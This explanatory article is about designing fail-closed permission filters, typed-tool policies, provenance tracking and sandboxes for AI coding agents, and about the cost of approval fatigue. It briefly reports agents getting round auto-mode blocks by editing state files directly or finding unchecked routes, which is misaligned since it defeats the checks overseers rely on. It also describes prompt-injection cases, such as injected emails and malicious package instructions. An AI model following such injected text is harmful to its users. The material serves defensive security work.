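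As with Rice's theorem, the result on prompts doesn't rule out a filter that refuses many harmless inputs, such as one that accepts only a narrow set of prompts it can fully check. The proof applies only to filters that accept harmless prompts with high probability.

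## What does a fail-closed design look like?

A designer who is willing to refuse some harmless inputs can make the filter accept only commands simple enough to read with certainty, or have the agent bypass the shell's text processing. The operating system can also limit what a command does, whatever its text contains.

### A small language of commands

The LangSec advice for a language that is already fixed is to accept a safe subset of it. For a shell, the subset could consist of plain words and one joining operator, `&&`, which runs the next command only if the previous one succeeded:

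- A line is one command, or several commands joined by `&&`.
- A command is one or more words separated by spaces.
- A word is one or more letters, digits, full stops, slashes, hyphens or underscores.

This grammar leaves out quotation marks, variables, wildcards, redirections and nested commands. The shell therefore has nothing to expand, split or unquote after it divides the line into words. The language is also regular, so a finite automaton can recognise it in one pass.

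Let L be the set of lines that fit the grammar, and R the decision that the rules give for one command. For a line x with commands x₁ to xₙ, the filter returns

F(x) = min(R(x₁), …, R(xₙ)) if x ∈ L, and deny if x ∉ L.

Suppose the rules allow `ls`, which lists files, and `wc`, which counts lines and words, but require approval for every other program. The table shows the decisions for six harmless commands.

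| Command | What it does | In the grammar? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ls docs` | Lists a folder | Yes | Allow |
| `ls docs && wc notes.txt` | Lists a folder, then counts the words in a file | Yes | Allow |
| `mkdir drafts` | Creates an empty folder | Yes | Ask |
| `ls docs && mkdir drafts` | Lists a folder, then creates another | Yes | Ask |
| `wc "annual report.txt"` | Counts the words in a file with a space in its name | No | Deny |
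| `ls *.txt` | Lists the text files in the current folder | No | Deny |

The filter refuses the last two commands even though they are safe. The designer could easily allow the `wc` command by adding simple quoted text to the grammar, because that text has a fixed meaning. The wildcard is harder to allow because its meaning depends on which files are in the folder. The agent can get the same information by listing the whole folder instead.

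This filter splits every line it accepts into the same commands and arguments as the shell does. That assumes the shell starts in a known state, where nobody has redefined `ls` or put another program in its place. The allow rules must also exclude wrappers and built-in commands such as `eval`, which can run other commands even when the line contains only plain words. The grammar doesn't limit which files an allowed program opens or what it does with them.

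### What Codex does with a script it can't split

OpenAI's Codex uses a similar subset. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, Codex splits a shell script into separate commands only if the commands are made of plain words and joined in sequence by any of four common operators. It then checks each command against the user's rules and applies the strictest decision. If the script contains a variable, wildcard, redirection, nested command or loop, Codex treats the whole script as a single call to the shell and checks that call against the rules.

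OpenAI describes this as conservative, which is true for allow rules. A rule matches the beginning of a call, and an unsplit call begins with the name of the shell, so a rule that allows a program inside the script can't approve the call. But the same documentation implies that a rule forbidding that program wouldn't match either. If a forbidden command included a variable, Codex could therefore treat it as an unmatched call instead of refusing it. Claude Code's old 50-part cap weakened deny rules in a similar way.

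The damage is limited because Codex's rules mainly control which commands may run outside its sandbox, and a script that matches no rule doesn't gain that permission. A user could also add a rule that forbids unsplit shell calls or requires approval for them. A rule that allows the shell itself would be a serious mistake, because it would approve every script Codex couldn't split.

### Starting a program without a shell

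On Unix-like systems, a program can start another program without a shell by giving the operating system the other program's name and a list of arguments, each a separate string. The system then starts the program with exactly that list. Much of a shell's work is turning a line of text into such a list.

An agent's tool can take the list directly from the model. The agent's software parses the tool call once, and the filter checks the same list that the operating system receives. A file name with a space is one item, so the filter can approve the `wc` command that the small grammar rejected. No shell expands wildcards, so if the list contains `*.txt`, `ls` looks for a file with literally that name.

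A better shell parser shrinks the disagreement set D, but an attacker can still search for the inputs that remain in it. When the filter and the operating system use the same list, A(x) = B(x) for every x, so D is empty. As with any shared parser, this holds even if the software that parses the tool call has a bug.

Database programmers made the same change to prevent injection attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) attributes the solution to parameterised queries, which fix a query's structure before adding the user's text, rather than to better detection of malicious queries. Momot and colleagues report that the eventual fix for the disagreement between Android's signature checker and installer included using the same parser for both.

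The guarantee holds only if nothing changes the list between the check and the start of the program, and the program doesn't treat any of its arguments as code. If the list starts a shell and passes it a script, the shell parses that script, so the input is again interpreted a second time. Interpreters and wrappers cause the same problem.

An argument list removes ambiguity about where each argument begins and ends, but the filter must still account for what each program does with its arguments. Even ordinary programs interpret options differently: `-o` might mean "sort the output" in one and "overwrite this file" in another.

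### Typed tools and rules for their arguments

A typed tool has a fixed purpose and a declared type for each argument, such as a number, a string or a list. For example, a tool for sending messages might take only a recipient and some text. A designer can then write rules about the recipient without knowing the conventions of a command-line program.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter for tools of this kind. Each rule allows or forbids a tool under certain conditions, such as a particular recipient or a number below some maximum. Forbidding rules take precedence, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. By default, the agent then receives an error message explaining why the call was blocked, so it can try another way to do the task.

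The right permissions depend on the task, so a language model writes the initial policy from the user's request. It also proposes changes as the agent learns more. Those proposals can't be trusted, because the model may have read injected instructions by then. Progent therefore checks each one with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

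A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Unless a policy change only shrinks the set of allowed calls, it counts as an expansion and needs approval from a person or from a rule the user has set in advance. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement. The system can compare the old and new policies because they use a small language of conditions instead of arbitrary code.

In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. The task on the list is to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The agent needs approval to read the emails and post messages. Once the agent has found the user's Slack name, Progent automatically narrows the policy to that recipient. One of the emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if the model that writes the policy follows this instruction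 and adds a permission to forward the emails, the solver identifies the change as an expansion, which the approver can refuse.

Progent did well on two prompt-injection benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Attacks that succeeded without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking, messaging, travel and office tasks) | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| ASB (ten kinds of agent) | 70.3% | 3.9% |

The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as they did without Progent. These tests automatically approved every expansion to simulate a careless user, so they mainly measure how well the model writes policies. On AgentDojo, the initial policy alone reduced the attack success rate to 2.5%, and careful human review reduced it to zero. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so a reviewer would have had few to judge.

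Progent can't stop an attack that uses only the calls a task requires. For example, text in a hotel listing might lead an agent to book that hotel instead of a better one. Shi and colleagues excluded two AgentDojo attacks of this type. The guarantee also doesn't cover the effects of allowed calls. If an allowed tool is a shell, a rule about its text argument has all the weaknesses of other text rules.

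Narisetty and colleagues repeated the AgentDojo test with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Progent reduced successful attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, averaged over three runs. An attack designed with knowledge of Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. One hand-written attack against a weak model is only modest evidence that Progent withstands attackers who adapt. Narisetty and colleagues warn that most defences of this type have faced only fixed sets of attacks. Many earlier defences, including injection detectors, also looked strong on such tests, but adaptive attacks later succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of a group of twelve.

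### Tracking where data came from

A rule about an argument's value may not be enough, because an address from an injected email can look just like one from the user. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps a record of where each value came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

1. One model receives the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. It never receives the untrusted text.
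2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs a fact from untrusted text, such as an address in an email, the interpreter gives the text to a second model. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

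An injected instruction can make the second model return the wrong address, but it can't add a step to the plan. The policy can then block the agent from sending a private document to an address that came from an untrusted source.

With this protection, the agent completes fewer tasks. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection covered by its threat model succeeded. CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

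CaMeL assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, which is false if the user pastes in text that contains an injection. Information can also leak through the plan's choices. If a plan contacts a website only when a private number is above some threshold, the contact reveals something about the number without sending it. The CaMeL paper demonstrates such side-channel leaks.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) objects that even restricted Python has features that make a plan difficult to analyse before it runs. CaMeLoT, published in September 2026, addresses part of this problem by converting the plan into a finite-state machine and checking every path through it before any tool runs. Suppose a plan reads the messages in a channel, extracts someone's address from them, and sends a message to that address. If the policy requires a trusted recipient, CaMeLoT rejects the plan at once. CaMeL alone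 would read the messages and run the second model to extract the address before it blocked the send.

CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about a whole task. For example, a security team could require an agent to resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opens. Checking a single call can't establish that the agent will do this. If a plan breaks a rule, CaMeLoT gives the planning model an example of a path that breaks it and a limited number of attempts to repair the plan.

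The analysis treats a loop as if it could repeat any number of times, so it covers every real path and some that could never happen. The resulting estimate, M(x), errs on the side of being too large, so Nikolaou and colleagues accept that CaMeLoT may block some safe plans. While the plan runs, CaMeL still checks anything that depends on actual values.

Related systems attach labels to data without adopting CaMeL's whole design. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, by Costa, Köpf and colleagues, describes FIDES, which tracks both how confidential and how trustworthy data is. A policy in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) lets an agent read any file but blocks outgoing email once the agent has received both untrusted and sensitive data. The agent still completed a harmless task in all five trials, though that is a very small test.

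Labelling also needs a safe default. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed form of FIDES treats a value as trusted if its label was forgotten. This default fails open. Treating unlabelled values as untrusted would make it fail closed.

### Limiting effects with a sandbox

Typed tools suit tasks such as sending messages and booking travel. Programmers also need agents to run compilers, test suites and scripts, whose behaviour no tool designer can fully specify. A sandbox lets these programs run but limits what they can do.

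Let C be the set of effects that the sandbox permits. If the sandbox works, then for every command x and every state s,

E(x, s) ⊆ C.

If C ⊆ P, every command is safe to run under the policy, and the filter no longer needs to estimate a command's effects from its text. It only has to make sure the command runs inside the sandbox.

Claude Code's sandbox lets shell commands write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds. It also blocks direct connections to the network. Traffic has to go through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each host name against a list of permitted hosts, which starts empty.

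The operating system enforces these limits on the running process, and Anthropic notes that they also cover any scripts and programs the command starts. By the time a process tries to open a file, the shell has already replaced every variable and wildcard, so the system checks the actual file, and a 50,000-character command with ten layers of wrappers is under the same limits as a short one.

File and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic warns that without network limits, a hijacked agent could send private keys out, and without file limits, it could alter other parts of the system to gain network access. By default, Codex runs local commands without network access and lets them write only within the active workspace, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

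A sandbox restricts only what runs inside it. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and unavailable on native Windows, and the program's own file tools and hooks run outside it. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may ask to retry it outside. An allow rule that matches the command also approves the retry, so a rule meant to avoid prompts can let the command run outside the sandbox. Users can turn off these retries.

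Users can also list commands that should always run outside the sandbox. Claude Code has to compare this list with the command's text, and it keeps a line in the sandbox if the text is hard to interpret. If a line joins several commands, every one must match the list, and a redirection to a file or a nested command keeps the whole line in the sandbox.

### What a sandbox still lets through

In practice, C usually includes effects that the user wouldn't permit. The agent needs to edit the project's files, so a command can also delete or corrupt them. By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold passwords, unless the user blocks access. Claude Code can instead give commands a placeholder for a password and have the proxy insert the real password only in requests to chosen hosts.

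A permitted host can receive stolen data as well as legitimate requests. Anthropic gives GitHub as an example of a domain broad enough to create this risk. *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that if a sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send private data in a plausible message. CaMeL's labels can help because they let a policy distinguish two emails that the sandbox would treat the same.

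Network rules also depend on hostnames, which can point to different addresses at different times. Codex looks up a host's address before allowing a connection and blocks addresses on private networks. OpenAI says this reduces the risk that the name will point to a different address a moment later, but doesn't eliminate it. To eliminate that risk, the program would have to connect to the exact address it had checked.

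A sandboxed command can have effects that appear only after it finishes. For example, it can write a script that a person later runs with full access. Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes to shell startup files in the working folder and to its own settings, because such changes could give later commands more access. It can't protect ordinary project code this way, because editing that code is the agent's job.

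A sandbox therefore works well with a filter for the actions that cross its boundary. OpenAI describes using Codex this way, with rules that let common harmless commands run outside the sandbox without approval and that block certain dangerous ones or require approval for them.

### Rules for handling limits

Each of these designs can still fail to complete a check. A line may be too long to parse, a solver may run out of time, or the proxy may fail to look up a host. Four rules prevent these failures from allowing an unchecked action.

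The filter and the executor should read each limit from the same place in the code, because separate copies can become inconsistent, as they did in OpenClaw. If they share a parser, it can enforce the limits for both. It should check the input's length first, then stop as soon as the input exceeds the permitted depth or number of parts.

When a call exceeds the limit of what the filter can check, the filter should refuse it rather than ask a person, because asking would weaken deny rules. The refusal should name the limit so that the agent can divide the work into smaller calls that the filter can check completely. Codex's rules have a field for the reason behind a decision, and OpenAI recommends using it to suggest an alternative when a rule forbids a command.

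**A fail-closed design treats errors as refusals**, including crashes, timeouts and answers that the program can't read. When Codex's model-based reviewer fails or times out, the action doesn't run. Codex's network proxy also blocks a host if the lookup fails. If a solver can't determine whether a change expands a policy, the system should treat it as an expansion.

The rules themselves can also contain errors. According to Anthropic, if a path in a Claude Code rule isn't a valid pattern, a deny rule still protects that exact path, while an allow rule approves nothing. The sandbox's list of denied network addresses is less consistent. If an entry has several possible readings, Claude Code blocks all of them, but if it has no possible reading, Claude Code blocks nothing. It would be safer for Claude Code to refuse to start until the user corrects the entry.

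A fail-closed filter should be tested at its limits. If a filter accepts at most 20 joined commands, boundary tests like those OpenClaw needed would use lines of 19, 20 and 21 commands, first with only allowed commands and then with a forbidden one at the end.

| Commands in the line | All allowed | Last one forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | Allow | Deny |
| 20 | Allow | Deny |
| 21 | Deny | Deny |

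The developers should compare these results with the executor's parser, and also repeat the tests with the filter stopped, delayed beyond its time limit, and returning an unreadable answer. In all three cases, the agent should refuse to run even the harmless lines. Users who write their own rules need tests too. Codex lets them attach examples of commands that a rule should and shouldn't match, and checks those examples when it loads the rule.

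## What does failing closed cost its users?

A filter that refuses whatever it can't check will refuse some harmless commands. Someone then has to approve each one by hand, rewrite it or do without it. This can also make the agent less safe, because people who tire of the filter can approve everything it asks about or switch it off.

### Interruptions, delay and upkeep

Suppose an agent makes 200 harmless calls that need a check. A filter that asks about each one interrupts the user 200 times. A reviewer that wrongly stops 8.5% of harmless calls, as the fast stage of auto mode does on its own, would stop 17 of them. Using both stages lowers the rate to 0.4%, or an average of 0.8 calls.

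The interruptions are short, but they add up. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 34 people approve or refuse each of 18 actions in a simulated day of email and travel. They spent 142 seconds on average, or about 8 seconds per prompt. At that pace, 200 prompts would take 26 minutes, not counting the time people need to return to what they were doing. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) quote a developer who complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of using an agent to work faster.

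Replacing the person with a model removes most of these interruptions. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's product blog, says Claude Code now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. But the model delays each call it reviews, and on some plans customers pay for the text it processes. It also still blocks some calls, with at least one block in about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto. Gusto takes this as a sign that the model is useful, though the figure doesn't separate correct blocks from false alarms.

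Rules and sandboxes need upkeep as well. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. A platform manager at the healthcare company Garner Health described to Vorwerck a tedious cycle of adding commands to an approved list by hand, then finding that the filter still rejected commands that piped output from one program to another. Rejecting combinations the filter can't match is good for security, but it made more work for the people maintaining the list every time the agent tried something new.

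### A dangerous command among ordinary prompts

People might accept these costs if their answers to the prompts made them safer. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study that tested this. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and had them do coding work with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it did nothing, because only the text had changed.

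The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the other figures in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

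If a command had needed approval from both the testers and auto mode, 943 would have been stopped, only six more than auto mode stopped alone. Those six were about 5% of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so the testers were a poor backup for auto mode in this experiment.

The testers also got worse at catching dangerous commands as they answered more prompts. They refused about 17% of those that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

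The study has important limits. Anthropic was testing its own product, and published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The task was artificial, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so a bad approval couldn't destroy their files or expose their passwords. A programmer with months of work on the same machine might read more carefully. Anthropic didn't report how often testers refused harmless commands, which matters because a person who refused everything would have scored 100%.

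Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about the security of AI agents, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that it still missed 11% of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. He worries, for example, about a malicious package whose instructions tell the agent to install a second package before running the tests. The command would look like ordinary setup work to both a person and auto mode.

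Anthropic also compared manually approved sessions with auto mode sessions, using real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each one for harm and for whether the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Unlike the tester study, this comparison covered real projects, but users chose their own modes, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

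### What happens when a filter asks

Many of the filters in earlier sections escalate to a person when they can't finish a check. Let q be the probability that this person refuses a dangerous command. The command then runs with probability

1 − q.

If users approved dangerous commands as often as the testers did, a permission prompt would let through about 86% of them, and about 95% late in a long session. Prompting the user would then be much closer to allowing a command than to denying it. For example, Claude Code's old 50-part cap could turn a denial into a prompt, and most of the forbidden commands affected would then have run. The testers were also judging plainly dangerous commands, and a command too long or tangled for the filter to parse would probably be harder for a person to judge.

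The refusal rate varies, however. In Yan's simulated day, people who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task. Seven of the 18 actions did so, which gave participants a reason to keep reading, and each prompt described the action in plain language with the recipient or the amount of money involved. Some of the excesses were minor, such as adding $12 of travel insurance. None of the participants worked in the software industry. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most, but fewer prompts and clearer wording are both plausible reasons for the better result.

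Approval prompts for shell commands rarely explain what the command will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial agents show only the raw command on a single line. Prompts that preview changes are usually for file edits, and prompts that summarize intent are usually for whole plans. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 31 of them, the user approved a prompt that didn't explain what the command would do to the files. A short command can be as uninformative as a long one if it only starts a script.

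Letting people write rules in advance didn't solve the problem either. Yan had another group choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the prompt appeared. They then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that judged every action. Overall, the rule-writers blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. A person had approved most of those that ran, and only 15 of 148 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

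### Warning fatigue

Security researchers had seen people ignore warnings long before AI agents existed. tianpan.co (2026), a software engineering blog, cites *Alice in Warningland*, a 2013 study in which Chrome users clicked through 70.2% of warnings about insecure connections. Salerno and colleagues summarise research that found people pay less attention to a warning the more often it appears, an effect called habituation. A warning's design also affects how people respond.

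Developers report the same habits with agents. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, so the true ones could well be worse.

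However, about 77% of them said they checked more carefully when a request involved writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges, and 64% said they did when a request was unexpected. This should help them catch an obvious deletion, but it helps less when a nested command or a script hides the deletion, because they don't see the cue that would make them slow down.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. Sixty-four percent often did so for at least one type, as did 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. How carefully someone reviews code is therefore a poor guide to how carefully they review permission prompts. Code review also can't catch every harmful action, because a command can leak a password without leaving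 any trace in the code.

Developers who knew about the risks weren't more cautious either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how much and how long people had used agents. The survey can't establish the cause, and hearing about incidents seems unlikely to make people careless. But the result gives little support to the idea that more warnings would fix the problem.

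Developers who inspected the line-by-line changes in their code were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands and reading secrets, without scrutiny.

### From a strict filter to no filter

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and by August its figure was 97%. Most commands are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But a prompt that users nearly always approve soon seems like a waste of time, and they can stop it from appearing.

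Many users loosen or bypass permission checks. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand. Five percent allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which in practice allow almost anything. The share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Sixty-two percent of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

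A strict filter can therefore protect less than a lenient one. Tightening the filter produces more prompts, nearly all of them for harmless commands, so users learn to approve them without reading. Eventually they turn the prompts off or add a broad rule, which usually stays in place after the task that made it seem necessary is over. The filter then misses even the obvious dangers it used to catch.

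A strict filter can stop fewer dangerous calls overall than a lenient one if more users switch it off. If a share k of users keep a filter on, and it stops a share c of the dangerous calls they encounter, then it stops k × c of the dangerous calls across all users. In an invented example, a strict filter stops 95% of the dangerous calls its users encounter, but only 60% of users keep it on, so it stops 57% overall. A more lenient filter stops 85%, but 90% of users keep it on, so it stops about 77% overall. The real gap could be larger, because the people most likely to switch off a filter are those whose agents make the most calls.

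The settings figures fit this account, but they don't prove that prompts drove people to change their settings. From the start, some users may have wanted an agent that could run alone. The Decoder, reporting on an earlier Anthropic study, says that even new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. The file-damage reports provide more direct evidence. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* counts 80 reports in which the user had turned on automatic approval, and says that these users accept the risk because the alternative is answering hundreds of prompts per session.

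In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22.4% of respondents said they refused to grant blanket permission and preferred to answer each time. An organisation can also lock the settings so that users can't grant blanket permission, but it can't make them read the prompts. It is better to remove the need for most prompts, with a sandbox that makes routine commands safe to run or a reviewer that raises few false alarms.

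### Saving people for the decisions that matter

Users supervise Claude Code quite actively, but mostly outside its permission dialogs. According to Anthropic, they reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. *SWE-chat* (2026), which analyses real coding sessions, finds that users interrupt Claude Code or push back against its response after about half of their prompts.

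A plan is easier to judge than a single command because it explains the purpose of the work, and users review only one per task. The two rejection rates don't measure the same thing, since people may reject a plan just because they prefer another design. Still, the 39% rate for plans shows that users are willing to stop and disagree when the question seems worth their time.

This is the case for asking people rarely, about actions with serious consequences that are hard to undo. Suppose one dangerous call is hidden among the 200 harmless ones, and the filter catches it and sends every call it stops to a person.

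| What the person is asked about | Harmless prompts | How many prompts are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Every call | 200 | 1 in 201 |
| Calls stopped by a filter with 8.5% false alarms | 17 | 1 in 18 |
| Calls stopped by a filter with 0.4% false alarms | 0.8 on average | About 1 in 2 |

In the last row, a prompt usually means that something is wrong, so it is worth reading. But the person never gets to judge a dangerous call that the filter misses, and the more accurate setting in the table also missed more of the dangerous actions in Anthropic's March tests.

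Anthropic doesn't recommend auto mode for everything. In March it wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action, and in August it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. An engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that when he works on live systems, he turns auto mode off and checks each tool call by hand. The manager at Garner Health had auto mode stop approving messages to other people. Wu and colleagues found that 65% of the developers they surveyed wanted the agent to check with them before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code.

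Even careful experts can be led by the agent they supervise. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts used Claude Code for a realistic statistical analysis. At points that called for judgement, the agent favoured a randomly chosen option, and the analysts went along with it 86% of the time. Such questions often have more than one reasonable answer, so agreeing wasn't necessarily a mistake. But the result suggests that a prompt that includes the agent's own argument for an action may get a less independent answer than one that only describes the effects.

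An organisation that relies on human approval can test whether the approval process works. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers reject or edit proposals. To find out whether reviewers notice errors, it also suggests planting harmless but clearly incorrect proposals, which the system blocks before they take effect. If reviewers approve proposals without checking them, the agent has more autonomy than the policy allows.

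### When nobody is there to answer

Failing closed does more harm in an unattended run, because nobody is there to correct a mistaken refusal. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, told Vorwerck about an agent that started at 10 p.m. and worked until 5 a.m., producing three proposed code changes. If a filter had ended that run over a harmless command in the first few minutes, the company would have lost a night's work.

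False alarms become likely in long runs. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, and if the errors are independent, a job of 200 reviewed calls has a 45% chance of finishing without a false alarm, and a job of 1,000 has less than a 2% chance. A filter that ended the job at its first refusal would be nearly useless for work of that length, even with such a low error rate per call.

In auto mode, the agent can carry on after a block, so after a false alarm it normally has to retry only once. This works well when there is another way to do the task. If the blocked step is essential, such as downloading data the job needs, the agent may finish with incomplete work. It may also find a route that the filter doesn't check, as agents did in the outside test of auto mode when they edited state files directly.

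In March 2026, unattended runs ended when they reached either of auto mode's limits on repeated blocks. Anthropic described these limits as a backstop against a compromised or overeager agent that keeps trying to get the same result. According to its current documentation, runs that reach either limit now continue, although the blocked actions stay blocked. This saves jobs that false alarms would have ended. False alarms tend to come in groups. Anthropic notes that repeated blocks usually mean the reviewer lacks information about the user's systems, so it will probably repeat its mistake on the next attempt. But an agent under an attacker's influence also gets more attempts, and the reviewer could wrongly allow one of them.

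Teams can avoid some of these refusals by deciding in advance what a job needs. Claude Code's "don't ask" mode suits automated builds and tests, which run the same few commands every time, so exact allow rules can cover them. It's less suitable for open-ended research because nobody can list the commands beforehand. Before auto mode existed, the Nuro engineer had built a prototype for such work that let a small model approve the routine 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person on Slack. An agent that can wait for a reply loses some time to a false alarm but doesn't have to abandon the job.
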